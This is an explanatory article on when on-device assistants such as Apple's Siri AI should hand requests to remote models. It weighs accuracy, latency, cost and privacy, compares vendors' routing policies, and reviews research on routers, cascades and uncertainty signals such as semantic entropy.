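# When an on-device assistant should hand a user's request to a remote model

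## What the assistant has to decide

An on-device assistant, such as Apple's Siri, is software on a phone or computer that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks in the user's apps. Such assistants often combine a small language model that runs on the device (the local model) with a usually larger one on a server (a remote model). In a handoff, the device sends all or part of a request to a remote model. The router is the component that decides which model answers.

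In June 2026, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said the company aims to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). The assistant also has to consider privacy, because a handoff puts the user's words on a computer the user does not control, and some requests contain much more private information than the task requires.

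Two invented requests from the same person show that a model needs the private details in some requests but not in others. The first is, "Help me write to my manager asking for three weeks off from 2 March. I'm having a hysterectomy at St Anne's Hospital." A model can draft that email from the dates and the word "medical". The second is, "Which painkillers are safe after a hysterectomy if I take lithium?" Lithium is a treatment for bipolar disorder, and common anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen can raise its level in the blood dangerously high. A model can't answer this question without knowing the operation and the drug.

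### What each model costs

An assistant usually hands off a request because a remote model would answer it better. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 local models on about a million single-turn chat and reasoning queries. The best single model handled 71.3% of them, but it needs roughly a desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3-4B, which fits on a phone, handled about half. The paper's headline figure of 88.7% assumes that every query goes to the right local model, which no router achieves. The best local model succeeded on 88.9% of everyday chat queries but only 64.9% of queries from a large reasoning set.

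The gap between local and remote models grows when the assistant has to act as well as talk. In *OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6, a large remote model, with the local model Qwen3.5-9B in an agent program built around Opus. Success on GAIA, a test of multi-step assistant tasks, fell from 58.0% to 19.2%. Retuning the prompts, tool descriptions and settings for the small model raised it to 41.5%. So more than half of the loss came from using software fitted to a different model, and the rest is closer to a real limit of a model that size.

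Either a local or a remote model may respond faster. A local model needs no network, but phones generate text slowly. *Intelligence per Watt* measured 36.8 seconds per query for a heavily compressed Qwen3-4B on an iPhone 16 Pro, compared with 3.5 seconds on an Apple desktop chip. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra and found that those with 8 or 9 billion parameters took well over ten seconds to produce at most 100 tokens (short pieces of text, often words). They judged models of up to about 3 billion parameters fast enough for conversation. Their tests used only the phone's general-purpose processor, so specialized chips may be faster. On stronger hardware, local models can be faster than remote ones. In *OpenJarvis*, local setups finished long agent tasks about four times faster, although the cloud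 could still be faster for single questions.

Battery life is mostly a reason to send the request to the remote model. The iPhone drew 9.5 watts during those 36.8 seconds, or about 350 joules, which is somewhat under one percent of a typical phone battery. Ehsani and colleagues measured roughly 50 joules per summary for their smallest model and more than 300 for their largest. They also cite Nguyen and colleagues, who found that fetching text from a server usually uses less of the device's energy than generating the same text locally.

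Cost, however, is a reason to answer on the device. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a small model into a mobile app, gives April 2026 prices for OpenAI's flagship models of $0.75 to $5.00 per million input tokens and $4.50 to $30.00 per million output tokens. At those rates, a 200-token request with a 500-token answer costs between about a quarter of a cent and 1.6 cents. A local answer has no such fee, though the user has paid for the device and pays for the electricity. These costs matter more to a company that serves millions of people. In a simulation of 80.2 million queries, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a router with 80% accuracy cut costs by 59% compared with sending everything to one large model.

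Last, the assistant has to weigh exposure. A local answer discloses nothing, while a handoff discloses the request and any context the assistant attaches, and the context can be the larger disclosure. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Siri planned a party by searching the user's message history for a mention of coconut cookies. An assistant with that kind of access could send the medicine question along with calendar entries or old messages that the user didn't include.

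### Five possible responses

Faced with a request, the assistant can do one of five things.

1. Answer locally. This suits the leave request, since a short email is within reach of a small model. With the medicine question the danger is a fluent wrong answer that the user has no means of spotting.
2. Say that it cannot be done. Nothing leaves the device, and nobody gets misleading advice about lithium. But the user may simply paste the question into a chatbot, in which case the refusal has protected nothing.
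3. Send the request whole. The remote model gets everything it could use, and its operator receives the name of the hospital too.
4. Send a reduced version. The leave request becomes "Draft an email to a manager asking for three weeks of medical leave from 2 March", and the device can put the operation back into the draft if the user wants it there. The medicine question offers much less to cut.
5. Ask the user first. The user may know that the manager has already heard about the operation, or may not want a particular company to learn about the lithium. Each prompt takes attention, however, and people who see many of them answer with less care, a decline known as consent fatigue.

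The small model whose limits prompted the handoff also has to do the work of reducing the request. *PAAC* (2026) describes a system that cleans requests on the device before sending them. In one airline customer-service test, it used 47.0 seconds of on-device computing per task on an Apple M4 Pro. Cleaning the opening message took 29.6 of those seconds, because the message contained the customer's full record and the model had to write most of it out again with placeholders.

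An assistant can also combine these responses. It can try answering locally and send the request only if the answer looks poor, or it can show the user a reduced version of the request and ask before sending it.

### A rule for handing off

A simple rule helps to keep the considerations apart. It is an aid to exposition and comes from no product or paper. Hand off when

V × (p_remote − p_local) > E + I

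Here V is the value to the user of a right answer rather than a wrong one. The two p's are the chances that the remote and the local model answer correctly, so their difference is the gain in accuracy from sending the request. E is the harm or unease that follows from the operator receiving the information. I is the burden of interrupting the user, which is zero if the assistant does not ask. V, E and I have to be in the same unit, such as the amount the user would pay. Delay, battery use and money could be added as further terms, but they are usually small for a single request.

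*Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) gives rough numbers for the gain from using a remote model, comparing small local models with GPT-4o. On general requests, the local model Llama-3.1-8B won or tied against GPT-4o 87.2% of the time. On medical exam questions, it scored 60.7% and GPT-4o scored 79.5%. With another local model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the medical gap was 32 points. All of these models are old by now and the scores will have changed, so the useful part is the contrast between the two kinds of request.

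Suppose the user would pay $1 for a good email and $200 to avoid a wrong answer about painkillers. If the remote model is better in about 13% of general requests, the left side of the rule is 13 cents for the leave request. For the medicine question, a gain of 19 points makes it about $38. Both requests reveal the operation. The medicine question also reveals a psychiatric drug, so its exposure cost is probably higher, but it may still be the better one to send.

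Reduction can lower p_remote as well as E. Cutting the operation and the hospital from the leave request lowers E without changing p_remote. Cutting "lithium" from the medicine question also lowers E, but the remote model may then recommend ibuprofen. In that case p_remote could fall below p_local, and the user would have disclosed information and received a worse answer.

An assistant can't observe any of these terms directly. The wording of a request doesn't reveal its stakes, since a novelist checking a plot point could type the medicine question word for word. The assistant has to estimate the gain before the remote model has answered, and benchmark scores, which are averages over thousands of questions, are a poor guide to any single one. Any harm from exposure comes later and somewhere else. Apple lets users export a log of the requests that their device sent to its servers and to outside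 extensions, which shows what left the device but not what happened to it afterwards. When the assistant interrupts the user to ask permission, it can record a tap on "Allow" but can't tell whether the user read the prompt.

### When a disclosure is appropriate

Exposure is the hardest term to assess, partly because it depends on more than how sensitive the words are. Both sample requests contain "hysterectomy", so a filter that looks for medical terms would treat them alike.

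The theory of contextual integrity offers a way to tell them apart. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning flow that fits the norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or the workplace. Privacy in this sense does not require secrecy, so a patient who describes symptoms to a surgeon has lost none. Nissenbaum argues that an information norm has five parameters and that a description omitting any of them is ambiguous. The leave request involves two flows, one to the manager and one to the remote model.

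| Parameter | Email to the manager | Handoff to a remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The employee | The user, through the assistant |
| Recipient | The manager | The operator of the model |
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The employee | The user |
| Information type | Dates and a reason for absence | Dates, operation and hospital |
| Transmission principle (the condition on the flow) | In confidence, to decide on leave | As far as drafting the email requires |

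Workplace norms allow an employee to tell a manager about a medical absence in as much detail as the employee likes. Those norms don't entitle the operator of a language model to know the hospital's name, and the model doesn't need it to write the draft. The hospital's name therefore fails the test in the right-hand column, even though the user typed it willingly. The medicine question is more like a conversation with a pharmacist, where people share details because the advice depends on them.

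The parameters also identify cases that a list of sensitive words would miss. If the operation were for the user's mother, she would be the subject and would not have agreed to anything, and a prompt on the user's phone would not get her consent.

Huang and colleagues turn the theory into a test that a program can apply. They treat the user as the sender, the remote model as the recipient and task necessity as the transmission principle, so the assistant should send a detail if and only if the remote model needs it for the task. This test comes close to data minimization, the legal principle of disclosing only the personal information that a task needs. It is narrower than Nissenbaum's original theory, since she explicitly declines to equate privacy with minimization. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using a single recipient and a single principle oversimplifies norms that vary with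 role and purpose.

Few settled norms govern what people tell an assistant, so the comparison with the pharmacist has limited use. Nissenbaum proposes judging new practices by weighing the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. In her healthcare example, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. Similarly, a user who distrusts the handoff may never ask the medicine question, and may take the ibuprofen.

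### Who runs the remote model

The recipient parameter matters in practice because "remote" covers two different arrangements. The device maker may run the model and set the terms, or a separate company may run it under its own data terms, which makes it a third-party model.

Apple's June 2026 family of models includes two that run on the device and three that run on Private Cloud Compute, its server system, where Apple says that user data is never stored or shared with anyone, Apple included. The most capable of the three runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. "Maker-run" therefore means that the maker controls the software and the terms, though someone else may own the building. Apple argues that this arrangement can be trusted because it uses confidential computing, which is hardware and software built so that the operator cannot read the data, with proof that the device can check. Sullivan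 wrote in June 2026 that the security of the Google-hosted part would rest largely on Apple's word until Apple opened it to outside inspection.

Siri can also pass requests to ChatGPT, a third-party model. Under the 2025 version of Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, OpenAI must not train its models on requests from people who use the extension without an account. Once a user signs in, OpenAI's own policies apply, and Apple warns that OpenAI may log the request, attachments and session history and use them for training. The same request to OpenAI can therefore be subject to different terms, depending on a login that the user may have set up months earlier.

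Training is a use of information rather than a flow, and none of the five parameters covers use. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add it as a parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded. How the information is used could decide the medicine question. If a maker-run model and a signed-in ChatGPT account are about equally likely to get the painkillers right, E is lower for the model whose operator promises to keep nothing, provided the operator keeps that promise.

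## How current assistants divide requests between device and cloud

Apple released a beta of Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, on September 14, 2026, first in English. iPhone owners see a prompt to turn on Siri AI after updating to iOS 27, and beta testers waited between a few minutes and a few days for access, according to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*. People who decline, or whose phones are too old, keep the earlier Siri. Apple therefore runs two versions of Siri, which hand requests to ChatGPT in different ways.

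### The path of a request through Siri AI

Siri AI begins by collecting context on the device. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a layer, which Apple calls the system orchestrator, that coordinates an index of the user's content, the information on the screen and the tools that act inside apps. When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June, it said the index and the tools work entirely on the device. It also said Siri can match how a user normally writes to each recipient, and gave the example of someone who sends their manager short bullet points. So Siri may handle the request for an email about medical leave by drawing on old messages to the manager as well as the words the user typed.

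Which local model Apple uses depends on the phone. 9to5Mac (2026) lists two models, AFM 3 Core with 3 billion parameters and AFM 3 Core Advanced with 20 billion, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Among the iPhones on sale in June, only the iPhone Air and the two 17 Pro models could run the larger model. Apple advertises it for more expressive voices and more accurate dictation, so it may not keep more questions on the device.

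Some requests then go to Private Cloud Compute, and the one reason Apple gives is that the task needs a model requiring more computing power than the device has. Apple describes no confirmation step. Ranking notifications by priority happens on the device, while a description typed into Image Playground, Apple's picture generator, always goes to the server. The division is less clear for Siri because Apple lists Siri AI as a whole among the features that rely on server-side models, so the leave email may go to a server even though a phone-sized model could write it.

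Apple reserves AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model that runs in Google's cloud, for demanding work such as complex reasoning and tool use. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the custom Gemini-based model behind the new Siri has 1.2 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as AFM 3 Core.

The medicine question may also leave the device through a web search. Siri can search the web when a request needs up-to-date information, and Apple covers that service in a separate privacy notice. A question about painkillers and lithium could plausibly trigger a search, though Apple's example is a question about current events.

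Users get little information about a handoff when it happens. They can export a log of handoffs only if they have first turned on the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report. Apple may collect the approximate size of a Private Cloud Compute request, which feature sent it and how long it took, but not its content.

The earlier Siri has weaker privacy terms. Apple stores transcripts of Siri requests and may keep them for up to two years to improve its products, according to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* notice of February 2026. Staff may review some of them. The device may also send contact names, family relationships and the names of installed apps. Apple links this data to a random identifier that changes several times an hour, rather than to the user's account. The notice predates Siri AI, and Apple's promise to store nothing applies to processing on Private Cloud Compute. Apple may therefore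 store more of what a user says if they decline Siri AI for privacy reasons.

Apple's privacy page lists no switch that keeps Siri AI on the device. Shortcuts, Apple's tool for building small automations, does let users choose which model their own automations use. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 26 listed the on-device model, Private Cloud Compute and ChatGPT as options, and recommended the on-device model for simple requests and Private Cloud Compute for complex ones.

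Server capacity may also affect these handoffs. Apple plans to limit use of server-based features, with limits that vary with the complexity of requests and the demand on its systems, and it will sell increased access. A user who reaches a limit will have to wait until the feature becomes available again. Apple doesn't mention a fallback to the local model, which would avoid the wait if that model could do the same work.

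### How the handoff to ChatGPT changed

Before Siri AI, Siri could hand requests to ChatGPT, as Apple described in December 2025. The user first had to enable the ChatGPT extension, which was off by default. If the user asked for ChatGPT by name ("Ask ChatGPT to write a poem"), Siri sent the request directly. Otherwise, if Siri judged that ChatGPT might have a useful answer, it asked the user for permission to send the request.

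Users could turn that question off with a setting called Confirm ChatGPT Requests. Siri would then send text to ChatGPT whenever it determined that ChatGPT would help, but Apple told Mac users that Siri would always ask before sending photos or files.

Siri AI differs in not letting users turn off confirmation for ChatGPT requests. The iOS 27 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* still explains how to turn off confirmation, but notes that "This option isn't available if you're using Siri AI" and that "You must first ask ChatGPT before a prompt, photos, or files are sent". Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac* has the same wording. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* tells Siri AI users that "you can't turn off request confirmation" and that they should ask for ChatGPT explicitly.

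These statements agree that Siri AI does not send requests to ChatGPT without being asked. They don't establish whether a user who asks for ChatGPT also sees a confirmation prompt. OpenAI's phrase suggests a prompt that the user can't disable. Apple's note is consistent with a simpler design, in which Apple removed the switch because Siri no longer proposes ChatGPT and so has nothing to confirm.

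Apple's earlier wording favors the simpler design, in which a user who asks for ChatGPT by name sees no further prompt. In December 2025, Apple promised that users "will be asked before any of your information is shared", but the same page said that Siri sent explicit requests directly, so Apple evidently counted naming ChatGPT as permission. *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app*, by Biswas, is weak evidence for the same design. Testing a beta, Biswas chose ChatGPT from a menu in the Siri app and typed questions, and mentions no further prompt. However, Biswas was not looking for prompts, and the released version may differ.

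Biswas's test also shows that after a user explicitly picks ChatGPT, the text field reads "Ask ChatGPT" and later messages also go to ChatGPT. The app returned to Siri when Biswas started a new conversation, left one and came back, or reopened the app. It also switched back once in the middle of a conversation, after Biswas asked whether this was the Siri app. A user who asks ChatGPT for a dinner recipe and then types the medicine question into the same conversation might send it to OpenAI without meaning to.

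Mendes found in a beta that neither Siri nor ChatGPT could see what the user had told the other (*Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*). This limits the personal information that reaches ChatGPT. If a user had mentioned a hysterectomy to Siri while working on an email about leave, ChatGPT would not learn of it from that exchange. But the user also has to repeat any details ChatGPT needs to answer.

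OpenAI receives the request, any attachments, and the time zone, country, device type, language and feature in use. Apple hides the device's IP address but passes on a general location. Both companies say that if the user has signed in to a ChatGPT account, the account can save the requests in its history. Biswas signed in and found no such history, but OpenAI may still have kept a record of the requests.

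In terms of the first section's rule, the older Siri estimated the gain from a handoff and left the user to weigh the exposure. With Siri AI, the user has to judge both. This removes one source of interruptions and prevents a wrong guess by Siri from sending private text to another company. But a user who doesn't realize that Siri's answer about lithium is poor has no reason to ask for a second one. The change may also reduce OpenAI's traffic. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* reported that OpenAI was considering legal action against Apple over their partnership, partly because users had to ask for ChatGPT by name.

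### Whether Siri will work with other chatbots

ChatGPT is still the only outside chatbot that Apple's iOS 27 instructions cover. In June, however, The Next Web reported that the iOS 27 beta contained a system called Extensions, which would let users choose among ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It cited Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, who had reported that a settings panel and an App Store section were finished but switched off. Apple did not mention the system at its June conference.

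When iOS 27 came out, it still contained code for using other companies' models with Siri. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) describes what a developer known as pdfu found in private frameworks, which are parts of the system that Apple does not open to outside developers. One mechanism, Model Delegation, would let Claude appear in Siri the way ChatGPT does now. *Siri-Unterbau* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that an app could also replace the server model that Siri AI itself uses. Neither option was available to the public in September.

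The two mechanisms would affect privacy differently. Under the first, the user would presumably still ask for Claude by name. Under the second, another company's model could receive the requests that the device now sends to Private Cloud Compute without asking the user, and a single setting would decide who sees them. Apple has not said what data terms would apply.

### Apps that send requests themselves

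Other apps, such as writing or health apps, can send the user's text to any model their developers choose, regardless of Siri's settings. Apple controls this through its App Store rules. Since November 2025, guideline 5.1.2(i) has required developers to disclose clearly where their apps will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first.

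The guideline doesn't require permission for each request. A developer could reasonably read it as allowing one prompt when the user first opens the app, which would cover both the leave email and the medicine question months later. That protects users less than Siri AI's requirement that the user ask for ChatGPT. It is also harder to enforce, because Apple reviews apps before distributing them and can't easily monitor what a developer's server does with the text afterwards.

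### Why Siri AI is missing from iPhones in the EU

Siri AI is not available on iPhones and iPads in the European Union because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to let competing products work with theirs. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that regulators read the law as giving any rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launches. Apple argues that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos or change files.

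Apple had proposed a Trusted System Agent, an intermediary that would give other assistants access to the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU immediately and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

The Commission blames Apple for the delay. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the decision "Apple's and Apple's only", according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS, and said that nothing in the DMA prevents companies from launching new products. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Regnier also said that Apple had failed to develop interoperability solutions that meet EU privacy and security standards and had instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months.

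Under Apple's plan, Siri AI would have had access to messages and apps from the first day, while competitors gained theirs in stages. Apple and the Commission seem to be describing the same 18 months, which Apple calls a safe rollout and the Commission calls an exemption. Apple's security concern is real, but it applies to any assistant with such access, including Apple's own. It is hard to judge from Apple's statement whether the intermediary would have reduced the risk, because the statement describes it in a single sentence.

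Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke on June 30. Both sides called the talk constructive, but neither announced an agreement (Stanciuc, 2026). According to MacRumors (2026), an EU official contrasted Apple's case with Google's, in which changes to Android had led the Commission to open a formal consultation on how Google could comply. Apple's iOS 27 guide still lists Siri AI as initially unavailable on iOS in the EU.

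iPhone users in the EU who enable the ChatGPT extension therefore keep the older handoff, in which Siri can propose ChatGPT and users can turn confirmation off. Macs in the EU do get Siri AI, so someone there who owns both devices may find that the iPhone offers to send the medicine question to ChatGPT, while on the Mac they have to ask for ChatGPT themselves.

### Google, Samsung and Microsoft

The other large makers mostly divide work by feature, so the user's choice of feature determines where a request goes. The descriptions below are based on the companies' documentation as of the end of 2025, and some settings may have changed since.

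On Android phones, Google runs a small model called Gemini Nano on the device for specific tasks, such as summarizing recordings. The Gemini assistant, which is replacing Google Assistant, normally answers from Google's servers, so typing either sample request into it sends the request to Google with no separate handoff. The main privacy setting controls whether Google saves the conversation and uses it to improve its services. It doesn't move the processing to the phone, and Google keeps conversations for up to 72 hours even with saving turned off. Google has added Private AI Compute, a protected cloud comparable to Apple's, for some features on its Pixel phones.

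Samsung gives its users the most direct control. Since the Galaxy S24 in 2024, its phones have had a setting called "Process data only on device", which is off by default. Turning it on disables the Galaxy AI features that need a server, such as generative photo editing, but keeps those that can run locally, such as translation during calls. The guarantee is easy to understand because it doesn't depend on how a router classifies each request, but the setting blocks harmless requests along with sensitive ones. It also covers only Samsung's own features, so Google's Gemini, which is on the same phones, follows Google's settings.

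Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs are Windows computers with a processor designed for running AI models locally. If the user opts in, Recall regularly saves snapshots of the screen for later searching, and it stores and analyzes them on the computer. Click to Do recognizes text and images on the screen locally and then offers actions. Some of these, such as searching the web or asking Copilot a question, send the selected content to an online service. The Copilot chatbot runs in Microsoft's cloud even on a Copilot+ PC, though the shared name could easily lead buyers to assume it runs on the device.

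| Assistant and destination | Who starts the handoff | Default | What the user learns | Can the user refuse the cloud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI to Private Cloud Compute | The software | Sends without asking | Nothing beforehand; an optional log afterwards | No switch listed, short of leaving Siri AI off |
| Siri AI to ChatGPT | The user, by asking for ChatGPT | Extension off | The text field names ChatGPT in the Siri app | Yes |
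| Earlier Siri to ChatGPT | Siri or the user | Extension off; once it is on, Siri asks before sending a request of its own choosing | A prompt, unless the user has disabled it for text | Yes |
| Gemini on Android to Google | The user, by opening Gemini | Cloud | A general privacy notice | Only by not using Gemini |
| Samsung's Galaxy AI to a server | The user, by choosing a feature | Cloud allowed | A description in the settings | Yes, with one switch, at the cost of some features |
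| Copilot+ PC to Microsoft's cloud | The user, by opening Copilot or choosing an online action | Recall and screen analysis local; Copilot in the cloud | The name of the action or app | Yes, by avoiding Copilot and the online actions |

Only two rows of the table involve software that assesses an individual request and decides where to send it. The earlier Siri did this when it suggested using ChatGPT, a feature Apple has dropped from Siri AI. Siri AI does it when it uses Private Cloud Compute, and Apple justifies sending those requests without asking the user by the server's security. Apple has therefore kept automatic routing for servers whose software it controls and let the user choose when another company's terms apply.

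### What the companies don't disclose about routing

Apple says a request goes to the cloud when the task needs more computing power than the device has. It doesn't say which component makes that decision, whether the device tries the local model first, or how often the decision is wrong. It also doesn't say whether a weak connection, a low battery or busy servers can change the decision, or what share of Siri AI requests leave the device.

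The criterion doesn't account for how sensitive a request is. If computing power is the only test, the assistant treats a request about lithium and a request about a train timetable the same way whenever they are equally hard. Apple might defend this by arguing that nobody can read what Private Cloud Compute processes, so exposure would be close to zero for every request. That defense depends on the security of the servers, and it wouldn't apply to another company's model if Apple opened the Extensions system.

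Apple also says that its software is designed to identify the data a model needs, but doesn't explain how. In the leave email example, the user can see the sentence they typed but not which old messages to the manager, if any, Siri attached to it. The other three companies avoid some of these questions by assigning whole features to the device or the cloud. Their user documentation explained where many features run, but gave no general test for deciding where a feature should run, such as a minimum accuracy that a local model must reach.

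## Estimating whether the local model can answer

Researchers have built two kinds of system for deciding whether a request needs the remote model. In one, a router reads the request and picks a model before either answers. In the other, called a cascade, the local model answers first, and the device hands off the request if that answer looks doubtful.

Both designs began as ways to spend less on cloud models. FrugalGPT (2023) popularized cascades, while Hybrid LLM and RouteLLM (both 2024) trained routers to choose a model in advance. RouteLLM used 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples.

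Choosing in advance is fast because the local model never writes an answer that the device then throws away. But the router can use only the request, and a hard request can look easy. The medicine question is one short sentence in plain words, and nothing in it shows whether a particular local model can answer correctly about lithium and ibuprofen. A cascade can examine the local model's answer, but it has to generate one for every request, including those it then sends to the remote model. Neither design discloses anything before the decision if the deciding software runs on the device, whereas a router in the cloud has to receive the request to judge it.

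### Signs of a doubtful answer

The sign that takes the least computation is token probability. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so the device can average the log-probabilities of the tokens the model generated. A low average suggests that the model had several plausible ways to continue. But the score depends on wording as well as content. A local model may put most of its probability on one painkiller while splitting it between "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", two names for the same drug.

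The device can also ask the local model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning. A separate program puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, and then measures how widely the answers are spread across the clusters:

H = −Σ p(C) × log p(C)

The sum runs over the clusters, and p(C) is the share of the answers in cluster C. Dividing H by log k, where k is the number of answers, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

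Suppose the local model answers the medicine question ten times. Seven answers recommend paracetamol (under either name), two recommend ibuprofen and one recommends codeine. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so with natural logarithms H is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Dividing by log 10, which is 2.30, gives a score of 0.35. The score ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to 1, when all ten have different meanings.

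A score of 0 doesn't mean the answer is right. If all ten answers recommended ibuprofen, they would agree perfectly and the device would keep a dangerous answer. Token probability can in principle catch this error if the model gave the answer a low probability each time.

Agreement is also hard to measure when a request has no single short answer. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), several answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" correctly named Canberra but added different invented details, so the program put them in separate clusters and reported almost maximum entropy. Comparing only the short final answer solved the problem. That works for the name of a painkiller, but ten good drafts of the leave email would all differ and contain no final answer to compare. In tests with eight samples per request in *Disagreement-Guided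 Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), the extra samples helped agreement-based routing on math problems, where answers are easy to group, but not on database queries or code.

*Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of signals. It covers eight signals in more than 1,500 settings, using eight small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, two larger models and 14 sets of questions. Perplexity, a measure based on average token probability, and two trained probes consistently ranked highest. The probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether its answer is correct. One was trained on the same kind of questions as the test, and the other only on different kinds. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked poorly, so a stated confidence of 90% is a bad basis for deciding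 whether to hand off a request.

These results are good for phones, because perplexity and probes require the model to generate only one answer. Chuang and colleagues also found that small models came close to large ones on the requests where the small models' confidence was highest. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, a model with 4 billion parameters nearly matched GPT-4o mini on the 20% of questions where the smaller model's confidence was highest.

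To use a signal, the device needs a threshold above which it sends the request. Chuang and colleagues set thresholds using 13 of their question sets and applied them to the fourteenth. The results were close to those from thresholds set on the fourteenth set itself, because the spread of confidence scores depended mostly on the small model and the signal, and little on the questions. A device maker might therefore set a threshold before release, without collecting users' requests, but would have to set a new one whenever it updated the local model. Even if a threshold produces the expected number of handoffs, the device can still send the wrong requests, since one signal that tracked a Microsoft model's correctness well on arithmetic failed on common-sense questions.

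### When the remote model would do better

A wrong local answer justifies a handoff only if the remote model would get the request right. These are different things to predict, as Pishehvar and colleagues show with three levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Local model | Remote model | Does a handoff help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Right | Right | No |
| Medium | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| High | Wrong | Wrong | No |

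The local model is more likely to answer harder requests wrongly, but a handoff is most likely to help with requests of medium difficulty. A device that first hands off the requests its local model seems least likely to answer correctly may start with those that neither model can answer.

Pishehvar and colleagues measured the difference in October 2026 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a small model with 1 billion parameters and a large one with 12 billion. Out of every 100 problems, both models solved about 28, only the large one solved 20, only the small one solved 9, and neither solved 43. So the small model failed on 63. A perfect detector of its errors would send all 63 to the large model, which would still get 43 of them wrong. If these were personal requests, the user would have disclosed something in each of those 43 cases and gained nothing.

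AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With ten samples per problem, semantic entropy scored 0.871 for detecting the small model's errors but 0.734 for detecting problems where a handoff would help. On a second set of 150 problems, the scores were 0.863 and 0.648.

Even so, the signal was useful. Sending the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model produced 52.8% correct answers, compared with 43.5% when the same number were chosen at random. Sending every problem to the large model produced 48.4%. Selecting by entropy beat using the large model alone because it left the small model some problems that it solved and the large one would have missed.

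Entropy can also have a high AUROC without beating a much simpler rule. On an earlier test of generated arithmetic problems, entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Pishehvar and colleagues then tried multiplying the number of digits in the question by the number of operations, which scored 0.839 and 0.830. This rule did about as well as entropy without needing ten samples and a clustering program. On GSM8K, entropy clearly beat a comparable measure of difficulty, the number of steps in the worked solution, which scored 0.649. An assistant maker should make this comparison before adopting repeated sampling, because without it entropy looks equally good on both tests.

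A larger model won't help with some requests because it lacks the necessary facts too. PopQA asks about obscure people and things, and in a small trial, Pishehvar and colleagues found that for 72% of the questions, neither model could give the answer. A web search would help more with such questions.

Noorani and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of handoffs, the best rule sends the requests where the remote model's chance of being right exceeds the local model's by the most (p_remote − p_local in the first section's rule). They also show that knowing only the local model's chance of error isn't enough. Their experiments estimated the true probabilities by heavy sampling. When at most 40% of requests could go to the large model, routing on the small model's chance of error did worse than routing on disagreement between the two models.

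One practical method estimates the gain from a handoff as the chance that the remote model's answer would differ from the local model's, minus the chance that two answers from the remote model would differ from each other. Suppose the local model recommends ibuprofen, while the remote model would recommend paracetamol nine times in ten and ibuprofen once. The first chance is 0.9 and the second is 0.18, so the score is 0.72 and a handoff looks worthwhile. If the remote model instead spread its answers evenly over five drugs, including ibuprofen, both chances would be 0.8 and the score would be zero.

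Noorani and colleagues train two predictors beforehand on answers from both models. The device can then get this score from the request and the local answer alone, without consulting the remote model. No one has to label the training answers as right or wrong, which makes the method practical for requests like the leave email. However, the method treats the remote model's answers as correct, so it works less well when that model is unreliable.

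*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) uses a mathematical identity to explain why a confidence score that detects errors well can still produce poor handoffs. The score's advantage over random handoffs grows with its ability to predict whether the first model is right, and shrinks with its ability to predict whether the next model is right. A score that mainly measures how hard the question is predicts both, so the two effects largely cancel. Bouchard simulated scores that all had an AUROC of 0.9 for the first model's correctness. When the scores reflected only that model's own errors, they beat random handoffs by 3.2 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. When they mostly reflected difficulty shared by both models, the result ranged from a gain of 2.0 points to a loss of 1.8.

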